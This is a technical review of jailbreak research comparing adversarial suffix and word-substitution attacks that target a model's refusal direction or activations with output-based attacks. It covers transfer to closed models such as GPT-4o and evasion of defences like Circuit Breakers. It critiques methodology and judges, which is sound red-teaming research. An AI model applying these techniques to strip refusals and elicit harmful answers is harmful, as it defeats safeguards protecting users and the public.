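Activation-Guided GCG, a method from Cakar and colleagues, keeps GCG's search but replaces its output objective with losses based on the refusal direction. For each objective, they ran 200 search steps on AdvBench requests to find one suffix. They then appended the suffix to new harmful requests and scored Llama-2-7B's replies with a list of refusal phrases, Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier.

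| Attack | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GCG with output objective | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One layer and position, squared projection | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| One layer and position, plain projection | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One layer, all positions | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One position, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All layers and positions | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
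| Directional ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The suffix from the widest loss scores 0.91 on the phrase list, close to the 0.98 for ablation. On the HarmBench judge, the suffix scores 0.01 and ablation scores 0.62. At least 90% of replies to this suffix therefore avoided all the listed phrases without giving a harmful answer.

One reason is that the phrase list detects refusals poorly. With no attack, 39% of replies contained none of its phrases, yet the other two judges found no harmful answers. The suffix raised the phrase score from 0.39 to 0.91, an increase of 0.52.

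A second reason is that a low refusal component doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The model may ignore the request, decline in unusual words, or repeat the question, as Llama-2 did in Hu and Wang's experiment. The success rates don't show which of these happened.

Ablation works much better than the suffix on the same model, probably because it changes only the refusal component and stays active while the model generates its reply. The model therefore keeps an accurate representation of the request. A suffix disturbs many other parts of the activation, and its loss covers only the prompt, so the refusal component can return once the reply has begun. Ablation's 0.62 also rules out the possibility that the suffix scored only 0.01 because Llama-2 lacks the knowledge to answer these requests.

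The choice of judge even changes which internal objective scores best. The widest loss scores best under the phrase list and Llama Guard, while the squared projection at one layer and position scores best under HarmBench. In their July 2026 paper, Cakar and colleagues favour the widest loss and the view that refusal is distributed. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, a workshop abstract for the same project, concludes the opposite, that a single layer and position works better and refusal is therefore localised. The published table can't support either claim, because it covers one suffix per objective and the HarmBench rates are between 0 and 4%.

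Under HarmBench, the best internal objective scores 0.04, compared with 0.00 for the output objective. The baseline was also weak. Cakar and colleagues cite a success rate of 88% for GCG on this model when it runs for long enough.

Output objectives can produce the same kind of empty success. Winninger and colleagues show a GCG suffix that made Gemma 2 2B output a promise of a hacking tutorial, followed by a refusal in the next sentence. *ECHO* (2026) describes this problem in a family of jailbreak searches, including GCG, that optimise for tokens signalling compliance instead of the harmfulness of the full reply. Its method ranks prompts by a harmfulness score for the complete answer. Internal and output objectives are both proxies for what the attacker wants, so a strict judge doesn't favour either in principle.

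### Changing only the objective

The clearest advantage that survives a strict judge comes from Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*. Their attack rewrites the request itself instead of adding a suffix. For each word, a language model proposes substitutes with a similar meaning. The attack measures how far each version's activation $h(x)$ lies from $\mu$, the average activation of 128 harmless prompts at one chosen layer:

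$$L = \lVert h(x) - \mu \rVert$$

The search keeps a substitute only if this distance falls and a language model confirms that the request's intent is unchanged. After each pass through the request, the target model answers and the HarmBench classifier classifies the answer. The search stops at the first success or after 30 passes, and it needs activations but no gradients.

The target is the full average activation of harmless prompts, not just the refusal component. A search could in principle reach it by making the request harmless, so it is essential to check that the original intent remains.

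To test the objective, Mura and colleagues built a variant called LogitBreak. It uses the same substitutes, intent check and judge, but keeps a substitute if it makes the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing. They ran both methods on 50 AdvBench requests and seven models.

| Model | No attack | LogitBreak (output) | LatentBreak (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 8% | 54% |
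| Qwen 7B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The internal objective outperformed the output objective on every model, and by at least 30 percentage points on five of them. On Gemma and Vicuna, the output objective hardly improved on the original requests.

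Some of the gap may come from tuning. Mura and colleagues chose the layer for each model partly by measuring attack success on 50 AdvBench requests, but they describe no similar search for a good target sentence. This could matter a lot on Llama-3 8B, because their example target begins with "Sure", and Thompson and Sklar found that this model is extremely unlikely to start a response that way. Restricting the attack to synonyms also gives an output objective fewer options than it has in GCG, which can insert any token in the vocabulary.

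The choice of layers also complicates the result. In five of the seven models, the best layer was one of the last four. Arditi and colleagues warned that activations this late may represent only the first word of the reply. Optimising them may therefore be close to optimising the output directly, with a better target than "Sure". But this can't fully explain the gains, since the best layers for Vicuna and Phi-3 were earlier and the gains on those models were 42 and 44 points.

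The judge checks the search's output after every pass, so the search also has many chances to benefit from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed answers, independently each time, 30 checks would give an attack that never works a 26% chance of being counted as a success. Such errors could inflate LatentBreak's lead over an attack that submits a single finished suffix. They don't explain its lead over LogitBreak, which fails more often and so goes through more checks.

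Mura and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with a GPT-4 judge on Llama-2 7B. LatentBreak's success rate was 10.7% under the classifier and 12.0% under GPT-4, and GCG's was 32.7% and 32.3%. The gap was larger for the Simple Adaptive Attack, at 57.9% and 45.1%. That attack combines a long handwritten template with a search for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. The three attacks ranked in the same order under both judges.

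A better objective doesn't guarantee a better attack. In a comparison on 159 HarmBench requests, LatentBreak beat GCG on nine of 13 models, including Gemma 7B, where it succeeded on 59.8% of requests and GCG on 13.8%. But the Simple Adaptive Attack beat LatentBreak on eight of the ten models that had no special protection against jailbreaks. On Llama-3 8B, it succeeded on 91.2% of requests, compared with LatentBreak's 28.3%. On most models, the Simple Adaptive Attack's handwritten template and freedom to add text helped more than LatentBreak's access to activations.

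The other three models had been trained to resist attacks. LatentBreak scored between 5.7% and 23.9% on them, and the Simple Adaptive Attack scored below 2%. On one of them, R2D2, methods in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt did much better than either, with success rates of 57.2% and 78.6%. These methods use only the target model's replies. LatentBreak's prompts consist of ordinary words, so filters for unnatural text affected it less than they affected suffix attacks.

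### Does the search use the refusal signal?

An internal attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to its objective, as the random attention heads on Qwen showed. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger check in *Refusal Before Decoding* by reversing the objective, so that the search selected prompts the model seemed more likely to refuse.

Their attack adapts AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak template. AutoDAN creates variants by swapping in synonyms, ranks them by how likely they make an agreeing opening, and builds the next generation from the best. The probe-guided version ranks a candidate $x$ by a probe's estimate that the model will refuse it, read from the activation $h_l(x)$ at layer $l$:

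$$F(x) = -\,p(\text{refusal} \mid h_l(x))$$

Ranking this way requires running the model only as far as layer $l$. The model then runs in full on the highest-ranked candidates, GPT-5-mini judges the replies, and the search stops at the first success. Collu and colleagues tested both versions on 100 requests, with the same number of candidates and the same limit on rounds.

On Llama 3.2 3B, the unmodified template succeeded on 34% of requests, ordinary AutoDAN on 100%, and the probe-guided versions on 92 to 100%. On Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the rates were 4%, 87% and 82 to 96%. Probes in the earliest layers cut the time per round by roughly half or more. The reversed runs also succeeded on 90 to 99% of requests to Llama and 89 to 92% of requests to Qwen, so the high success rates do not show that the internal objective worked.

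On these two models, the probe's guidance therefore made almost no difference to the success rate. Swapping synonyms in a strong template over many attempts was enough. A team that ran only the forward version could easily have concluded that the attack worked because of the refusal signal.

Qwen-3.6-27B was harder to attack. The template alone never worked, and ordinary AutoDAN reached 89%. Probes after the first layer reached only 28 to 32%, while those about a sixth of the way through the model reached 79 to 82%. Only the ranking had changed, so this is good evidence that it matters on the larger model. Collu and colleagues didn't run the reversed objective there, where it would have been most informative.

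Accuracy on held-out prompts was similar across the layers, and the best probes exceeded 99% on all three models, so poor classification doesn't explain why the early-layer probes failed. These probes may respond mostly to individual words, in which case replacing those words with synonyms can change a probe's output without changing the model's decision to refuse. If so, an attack designer can't use accuracy on ordinary prompts to choose a layer.

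On the 27-billion-parameter model, each round took 4.8 to 7.1 seconds with the better probes, compared with 17.4 seconds with the output objective. The probes' success rate was 7 to 10 points lower, though with 100 requests, part of that difference could be chance. They may also save less time per successful attack than per round, because a less accurate ranking may need more rounds. The judging was unusually well supported, as a person who couldn't see GPT-5-mini's verdicts agreed with 98 out of 100 of them.

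### Speed, budgets and baselines

A faster attack is useful to a tester, who can try more requests with the same hardware, but the speed doesn't always come from the internal objective. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, report an attack that takes 93 seconds per request on Llama-2 7B, compared with 1,146 for GCG. RAID optimises soft tokens with a loss that combines an output objective, a refusal term and a term for natural text, and then converts the result into real tokens. Its refusal term is

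$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert a - p \rVert - \lVert a - r \rVert + m\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation at the end of the suffix, $p$ is the same activation after directional ablation, $r$ is the average activation for prompts that the model refused during the search, and $m$ is a margin. If the refusal direction $d$ has length one, $\lVert a - p \rVert$ is simply the size of the projection, $|d \cdot a|$. The term therefore rewards a small refusal component and a large distance from known refusals, and stops pushing once the second distance exceeds the first by $m$.

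RAID succeeded on 92.35% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2 7B when there was no system prompt. Nguyen and colleagues report GCG's rate as 88% in a table and 80% in the text. Both attacks reached 100% on Mistral 7B and Guanaco 7B, so those results can't be used to rank them. A one-sentence system prompt lowered RAID's rate on Llama-2 to 60% and GCG's to 20%, and a longer one with safety instructions lowered them to 20% and 0%, respectively.

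These results can't show how much the refusal term helped because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test RAID without it. They also don't name the judge. COLD-Attack, which they also tested, has no refusal term and scored 50% and 20% with the two system prompts, almost matching RAID. IRIS allows a simpler comparison because it adds a refusal term to ordinary GCG, but its main results concern transfer.

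The second method from Cakar and colleagues, Soft-GCG, shows how much time a search over soft tokens can save without any internal objective. For each position in the suffix, it keeps a list of scores $\phi$, one per vocabulary token, adds random noise $g$, and turns them into weights:

$$s = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The soft token is the average of all token embeddings with these weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98, 0.02 and almost zero at 0.25. Gradually lowering the temperature brings the mixture close to a single real token, so the final rounding changes little.

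Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. Cakar and colleagues also report a higher success rate for Soft-GCG, though they judged success only by checking for refusal phrases. Soft-GCG's loss is an ordinary output objective, so RAID's smaller speed advantage over GCG may well come from its soft tokens too.

GCG is an unreliable baseline because its measured success rate varies widely between experiments. On Llama-2 7B, Cakar and colleagues measured 0% under the HarmBench judge, using one suffix optimised for all requests and stopping after 200 steps. Mura and colleagues measured 32.7% under the same judge, using a separate suffix for each request and keeping the model's default system prompt. RAID's table lists 88%, measured without a system prompt. An internal attack that succeeded on 40% of requests would therefore seem much better than GCG if compared with the first figure,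 but much worse if compared with the last.

Choosing a shared suffix by its average loss over many requests, as is usual, can also make GCG look worse than it is. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out that this average still includes requests on which the attack already works. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the loss for a request is below 1. A suffix with losses of 0.1 and 1.5 on two requests has a lower average (0.8) than a suffix with losses of 0.9 on both, but it succeeds on only one request instead of two. Cakar and colleagues reported the suffix with the lowest training loss for each method, so this problem may have affected their baseline.

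*Breadth Beats Depth* proposes a loss that concentrates on difficult requests and a search that explores more suffixes instead of refining one for longer. It reports higher success rates for GCG-based attacks with these changes. Ben-Tov and Sharif had also ranked two GCG variants above the original. The studies that propose internal attacks don't compare them with these 2026 searches, so the internal attacks' lead over the current best output-based search could be smaller than their lead over plain GCG.

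### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and the four models that Winninger and colleagues attacked date from 2024 and have at most 3 billion parameters. Cakar and colleagues compared model sizes within one newer family, Gemma 3. Judged by the phrase list, the success rate was 100% on the model with 270 million parameters, 58% on the one with 1 billion, 34% on the one with 4 billion and zero on the one with 12 billion. The smallest model had become incoherent, so its 100% means little.

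The Gemma 3 experiment used Soft-GCG, which optimises an output objective, and the activation-based attacks ran only on Llama-2 7B. The results therefore don't show how attacks with internal objectives scale, although the paper's abstract describes larger models as resistant to both activation-based and suffix-based attacks. The evidence on output objectives is also inconclusive, because the budget was limited and Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes this kind of search harder.

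The best evidence on larger models comes from two searches that swap words instead of optimising a suffix. On Qwen-3.6-27B, probe guidance made the search more efficient without raising its success rate. On gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, LatentBreak succeeded on 17 of 159 HarmBench requests (10.7%), while GCG, AutoDAN, the Simple Adaptive Attack and a fourth output-based attack scored zero. Mura and colleagues didn't run LogitBreak on this model, so the word-swapping search itself may explain some of LatentBreak's advantage.

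## Whether text can reproduce an activation edit

In Cakar and colleagues' experiment, directional ablation made Llama-2 give harmful answers to 62% of requests, while the best suffix did so for 4%. A better search might close that gap. But if no text can have the same effect as ablation, users typing into a chat window can't cause the failure that ablation exposes.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that the effect of adding an instruction to a prompt can always be written as a change to the activations of the tokens that follow, although the change differs from token to token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a stricter result for a single attention head with the rest of the context fixed. Under a mild condition, changing the activation of one existing token can alter the head's output exactly as an extra prompt token would. The match becomes harder to maintain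 as the number of prompt tokens or edited positions grows. Neither result helps to find text that has the effect of a given edit.

### Exact matches and near matches

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost certainly no prompt can exactly reproduce an edited activation. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so there are finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. An edit moves one of them by a fixed vector, and for randomly initialised weights and the usual kinds of training, the probability of landing exactly on another point is zero. This remains true when the vector is a difference of means computed from the model itself.

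The theorem applies even to an edit too small to change a single word of the output, so it doesn't show whether text can come close enough to an edit to have the same effect. Testers need to know this, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question to future work.

The experiments don't settle whether text can reproduce an activation edit either. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations in three small models, but with edited activations it failed at the first token every time. This was to be expected, because at the first position the model has read only one token, so there are only as many natural activations as there are tokens in the vocabulary. There are far more possible token combinations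 for a suffix that has to match an edit at the end of a prompt.

In another test, the team gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model began to comply, but its activations were further from the edited ones than they were with no examples. So text can cause the same behaviour as the edit through different activations. However, the team measured distance across every dimension, and a long context changes many dimensions that have nothing to do with refusal.

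An edit can move activations far from natural ones without causing a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of edit move activations outside their natural range. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin in two dimensions. An edit that combines the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc, although both original points are natural. Adding a divergence $v$ to an activation $h$ is harmless if the next weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. It is harmful if $v$ activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused, because the edit then reveals a mechanism that plays no part in normal behaviour.

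Some edits stay close to the natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits to Gemma 3 that changed activation lengths no more than ordinary variation does and kept the cosine with the unedited activations above 0.99. The natural cosines were mostly above 0.997, so the evidence that the edits stayed close to natural is a little weaker for direction than for length. Each edit therefore has to be checked to see whether it produces an unnatural state.

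### Optimised text compared with a direct edit

Winninger and colleagues made this check for refusal in Llama 3.2 1B. They ran the model on 60 harmful requests in four ways: unchanged, with a random suffix, with a suffix from Subspace Rerouting, and with a direct edit. The suffix search and the edit targeted the same four layers and used the same refusal directions. The edit was

$$h' = h + a\,(d \cdot h)\,d$$

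which multiplies the projection by $1 + a$. Directional ablation is the case $a = -1$. The team used $a = -2$, which reverses the projection, so a value of 2.6 becomes −2.6. For the suffix they set a stronger target, $a = -3$, which would turn 2.6 into −5.2.

The optimised suffix and the activation edit both turned the activations away from refusal, but only the edit left them looking abnormal. In the middle layers, the unchanged, random-suffix, optimised-suffix and edited activations were all distinguishable. In later layers the first three converged, while the edited activations remained separate. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ, an optimised suffix disturbed the activations about as much as a random one.

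The edited activations also drifted back towards refusal between the edited layers, and each new edit pushed them away again. With the optimised suffix, the activations' cosine with the refusal direction stayed negative even at layers the search hadn't targeted. Winninger and colleagues suggest that later layers correct the edit because it produces activations outside the normal range.

The comparison favours the suffixes, though, because it included only those that had already succeeded. A suffix whose effect faded would probably have failed and been left out. The suffixes also had the stronger target. The experiment shows that some text can keep the refusal component low while leaving the activations fairly normal, but not that the effects of text generally last longer than those of edits.

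The effects of text can fade in the same way. When the team optimised three-token suffixes using a probe objective at a single layer, a third of the way through the same model, every attempt failed. Adding a second target near the end raised the success rate to 54%, but even in the successful attempts, the probes between the two targets gave "harmless" a probability of only about 0.6. With a third target, every attempt succeeded and that probability stayed close to 1 throughout.

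No one edited any activations in that test, so an unnatural state can't be the whole reason for the drift. A simpler explanation is that later layers compute refusal again. Winninger and colleagues estimated how much each layer directly contributes to making the first word of the reply a refusal rather than an agreement. They found the largest contributions near the end of the model, well after a change made a third of the way through. Later attention heads can also attend to the tokens of the request, which a suffix cannot alter. Even an accurate imitation of an edit at a single layer may therefore have little effect on the reply.

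Models sometimes recover from an edit in their written output too, but probably by a different process. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of responses, the model interrupted itself and produced a better answer while the edit was still active. An unedited model given an off-topic opening restarted more often, in 7 to 13.5% of cases, so restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text already written.

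### ActGCG on German and refusal

Winninger and colleagues suggested using a text search to test how natural a steering vector's effect is. If the search quickly finds text with the same effect, ordinary inputs can probably produce the behaviour, whereas a loss that stops falling early suggests that they can't. Akar used ActGCG to run this kind of test on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, matching the edited activations in four layers of each model.

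One steering vector came from the difference between German and English question-and-answer pairs, and the other was the reversed refusal direction. For German, Akar optimised a separate suffix for each of 30 English prompts and counted replies that a language detector classified as German. The success rates were 87% on Gemma, 97% on both Qwen models and 100% on Llama. For refusal, Akar used 22 harmful requests from different categories and judged the replies with both the HarmBench classifier and a list of refusal phrases.

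On Gemma, Akar also applied the edit directly at the closing tokens, which gives the success rate that a perfect imitation should have:

| Method on Gemma 2 2B | German | Harmful answer (HarmBench) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit at the closing tokens | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| ActGCG suffix | 87% | 27% | 91% |
| Cosine objective, same tokens | 53% | 23% | 100% |
| GCG with output objective | 37% | 14% | 36% |

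For German, the suffixes nearly matched the edit, working on 26 prompts compared with 27. For refusal, the suffixes produced 6 harmful answers and the edit produced 11, but the suffixes did better than the edit when scored with the phrase list.

ActGCG didn't always beat the output objective. On Qwen3 1.7B it did better for German (97% against 83%) but worse for refusal under HarmBench (41% against 50%). The German comparison may overstate ActGCG's advantage, since Akar tried only one target sentence for GCG.

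Akar then optimised a single suffix for many prompts at once and tried it on new prompts. Akar also tried it on related models, using the training prompts.

| Suffix made on | Tried on | German | Harmful answer (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Same model, new prompts | 73% | 32% |
| | Gemma 1.1 2B | 65% | 9% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Same model, new prompts | 80% | 59% |
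| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95% | 32% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 60% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Same model, new prompts | 97% | 36% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 95% | 5% |

Both kinds of suffix worked on new prompts, but the German ones transferred much better to other models, except Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the half-finished German suffix as fluent text and the search continued from there, the resulting suffix got German answers from Gemma 2 9B on all 30 new prompts. The same step didn't help with refusal, where no rewritten suffix exceeded 10% on another model.

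German may be a particularly easy case, because users can ask for it and models are trained to follow such requests. No equivalent plain request reliably turns refusal off. Akar tested only these two behaviours, so it isn't clear which is more typical.

### Why the refusal edit is harder to imitate

Much of the difference between the German and refusal results comes from the edit that the text was optimised to match. On Gemma, the edit succeeded on 90% of the German prompts but only 50% of the harmful requests, and none of the four strengths Akar tried did better than 50%. A suffix that reproduced the edited activations perfectly would probably do no better. The edit covered only the closing tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated refusal at every token, including those of the reply. An edit that covered more tokens might work better, but text would then have to match it at more positions.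 Akar's optimised prefix for German succeeded 60% of the time when it had to match the edit over only the closing tokens, but 33% when it also had to match the edit over the prompt.

The edit succeeded on 50% of requests and the suffixes on 27%, a gap that the weak target doesn't explain. With 22 requests, a difference of five successes could be chance, but there is also evidence that the search was inadequate. Doubling the number of steps raised the HarmBench rate from 27% to 32% on Gemma and from 41% to 55% on Qwen3 1.7B. Stronger evidence comes from the shared suffix on Gemma, which succeeded on 45% of its 22 training requests, close to the edit's 50% and well above the rate for suffixes tailored to each request. Text that works nearly as well as the edit therefore seems to exist, and the separate searches mostly missed it. Optimising over many requests may help by averaging out features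 of the target that are specific to one request.

A closer match doesn't guarantee a better attack. Akar saw no strong difference in how far the loss fell between the German and refusal runs, although their success rates differed greatly. In one of Winninger and colleagues' runs, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes worked, but the one with the lowest loss failed.

To measure how much the restriction to real tokens limits a suffix, Akar replaced the suffix with soft tokens. Since real tokens are a special case of soft tokens, the best soft suffix must match the target at least as well as the best real one of the same length. With the German edit at half strength, soft suffixes succeeded on 97% of prompts on Gemma and 93% on Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 53% and 80% for real tokens, so the discrete search was clearly a limitation there. At full strength, soft suffixes reached 93% on Gemma but only 70%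 on Qwen, below the 97% for real tokens, because many replies were empty. Soft suffixes therefore give an upper bound on how well a suffix can match the activations, but not on how often it produces the behaviour. Rounding the soft tokens to the nearest real ones produced no German answers.

The remaining explanation is that text can't reach the anti-refusal state. Mishra and colleagues' theorem can't explain why refusal differs from German, where suffixes work, because it rules out an exact match for both. A near match could still be harder for refusal. Their results for a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances of its activations suggest this may be so. With success judged by refusal phrases, an activation edit succeeded on 91% of 572 harmful requests, while a simple text attack that forces an agreeing first word succeeded on none. On the ordinary version, the edit succeeded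 on 99% and the text attack on 93%. But the failure of one simple attack is weak evidence that no text would work.

Akar ran the soft-suffix test only for German. Running it for refusal could help separate the last two explanations. If soft suffixes matched the edited activations much better than real tokens did, the problem would be the restriction to real tokens or the search over them. If soft suffixes also stayed far from the edited activations after a thorough search, it would be much more likely that no suffix of that length can reproduce them.

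## Transfer to models with closed weights

Commercial services don't normally return activations, so an outside tester can't run a search with an internal objective on a closed model. The tester can instead run the search on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try the resulting text on the closed one. This method can reveal only the failures that both models share. Companies that own closed models don't need a surrogate because they can read the activations themselves.

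### Why the attack has to be text

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why an activation edit made for one model usually fails on another. They consider two networks that compute exactly the same function but represent it differently. The first turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and reads them with $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The matrices cancel, so a change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by

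$$w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best edit for the first network, the second effect is zero on average, and the edit is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. In $H$ dimensions, the typical size of the second effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the first, which is 1.2% for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2 7B.

The same algebra suggests that internal objectives can transfer. If $w$ is the refusal direction in the first network, text that lowers the projection onto $w$ by 2 also lowers the projection onto the second network's refusal direction by 2, even though the two directions differ. Real models don't compute identical functions, so transfer between them depends on how similarly they respond to the text, which has to be tested.

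Gupta and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Soft prompts optimised on one language model almost never made others more harmful, even when the models' activations had the same number of dimensions. Text suffixes optimised on two vision-language models worked on 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%. There was some sign that rates were higher when the source and target were built on the same language model.

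### Do models share a refusal mechanism?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each model, listed the 100 prompts with the closest activations to each prompt. The models' similarity is the overlap between their lists, which doesn't change if the activations are rotated. In every highly similar pair, a jailbreak's strength on one model was a good predictor of its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models.

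The team then fine-tuned three models to imitate a model from another family, using only the other model's replies to harmless prompts. The fine-tuned models became more similar to the models they imitated, and attacks made on them transferred better. *AnchorRep* (2026) instead trains a model to represent text less like other models do. On an unmodified Mistral 7B, suffixes from just ten search steps worked on 30% of requests they weren't made for, but none worked on the retrained version. Both experiments change similarity deliberately, so they are better evidence than a correlation, although the retraining may have changed other things too.

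This is evidence that models represent text in similar ways, but not that they share a refusal direction. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that ablating the direction reduced refusals in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. This conflicts with earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who suppressed refusal in both Qwen and Gemma. Size may also matter, since *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. A small surrogate may therefore have a simpler refusal mechanism than the closed model it stands in for.

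### IRIS: a refusal term in the search

IRIS, which adds the squared refusal projections to an output objective, is the best-known evidence that an internal objective helps transfer. Huang and colleagues optimised one suffix on Llama-3 8B for each of 50 AdvBench requests, chose the suffix that worked on the most requests, and tested it on 50 new requests.

They chose a single suffix because, when they ran ordinary GCG on Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best one succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. This is surprising because no shared suffix could do better if GCG found the best possible suffix for each request. The search must usually stop well short of the optimum, so keeping the best of 50 runs is a simple way to improve results. The 88% is somewhat inflated because the team chose and scored the suffix on the same requests. The main test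 avoids this problem by using 50 new requests.

Huang and colleagues combined the refusal term with two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. They also tested SCAV, which guides AutoDAN with a probe and so has its own internal objective. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies.

| Attack made on Llama-3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
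|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| SCAV | 72% | 54% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% |

The often-quoted 76% success rate on GPT-4o, from AutoDAN with IRIS, depends heavily on AutoDAN's handwritten starting text, since AutoDAN reached 56% without IRIS. The 20-point gain amounts to ten of 50 requests and was measured with one chosen suffix per method, so its size is uncertain. GCG's rise from 2% to 22% with IRIS is harder to attribute to chance. However, the refusal direction used by IRIS isn't clearly better than the probe used by SCAV. When an attacker could try all 50 suffixes on each request, SCAV succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-4o and AutoDAN with IRIS on 86%.

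IRIS also changes the target answer, which could account for some of the gain. The team tested the parts separately on Llama-3, the surrogate model. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests, GCG with the refusal term and a standard target on 50%, and the full method on 58%. The refusal term therefore accounted for most of the gain, at least on the surrogate. However, success on the surrogate is an imperfect guide to transfer. A variant based on sparse autoencoder latents succeeded on only 16% of requests to Llama-3, but its suffixes worked on 20% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 8% for GCG with the refusal term and standard target.

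AutoDAN with IRIS also succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview and 66% of requests to o3-mini, early OpenAI models that reason before they answer. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 28% of requests to o3-mini. On HarmBench requests, which were not used to make the suffixes, the success rate for GPT-4o was 56% under the HarmBench classifier and 44% under Llama Guard 2.

Huang and colleagues also report 25% success against a Llama-3 model protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains on internal activations, compared with 2.5% for GCG. The comparison is indirect because the 25% comes from AutoDAN with IRIS, which includes a handwritten starting prompt, while the team took the GCG figure from the paper that introduced the defence. The defended model is also a fine-tuned relative of the surrogate, so success against it is little evidence of transfer to an unrelated model. The result does show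 that the defence is less robust than the low GCG score suggested.

The paper doesn't make it entirely clear how much access to the closed models the attack needed. It defines the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which suggests that the target's replies helped to choose it. Trying 50 suffixes on each of 50 requests takes 2,500 replies. But elsewhere the paper assumes an attacker who queries the target only once per request.

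### What predicts transfer

If suppressing refusal makes suffixes transfer, the suffixes that lower the refusal component most should transfer best. Ball and colleagues tested this with GCG suffixes made for 100 harmful requests, using 10,000 suffixes for each of two models and 100 for each of two others in the October 2025 version of their study. Let $h$ be the activation for the request alone, $h'$ the activation with the suffix added, and $d$ the refusal direction. They measured how strongly the request activates refusal ($d \cdot h$), how far the suffix pushes against it ($d \cdot h - d \cdot h'$), and how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions:

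$$\lVert h'_\perp - h_\perp \rVert$$

For example, if a suffix moves the activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection falls from 2.6 to 1.2. The push is 1.4 and the shift in other directions is 0.2.

The team then fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from all three quantities and their interactions. A coefficient of $c$ for a quantity means that increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^c$ when the other quantities are at their means.

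| Suffix made on and tried on | Request's refusal component | Push against refusal | Shift in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.43 | 2.46 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna | −1.37 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 | −0.22 (not significant) | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2, then Qwen 2.5 | −1.43 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
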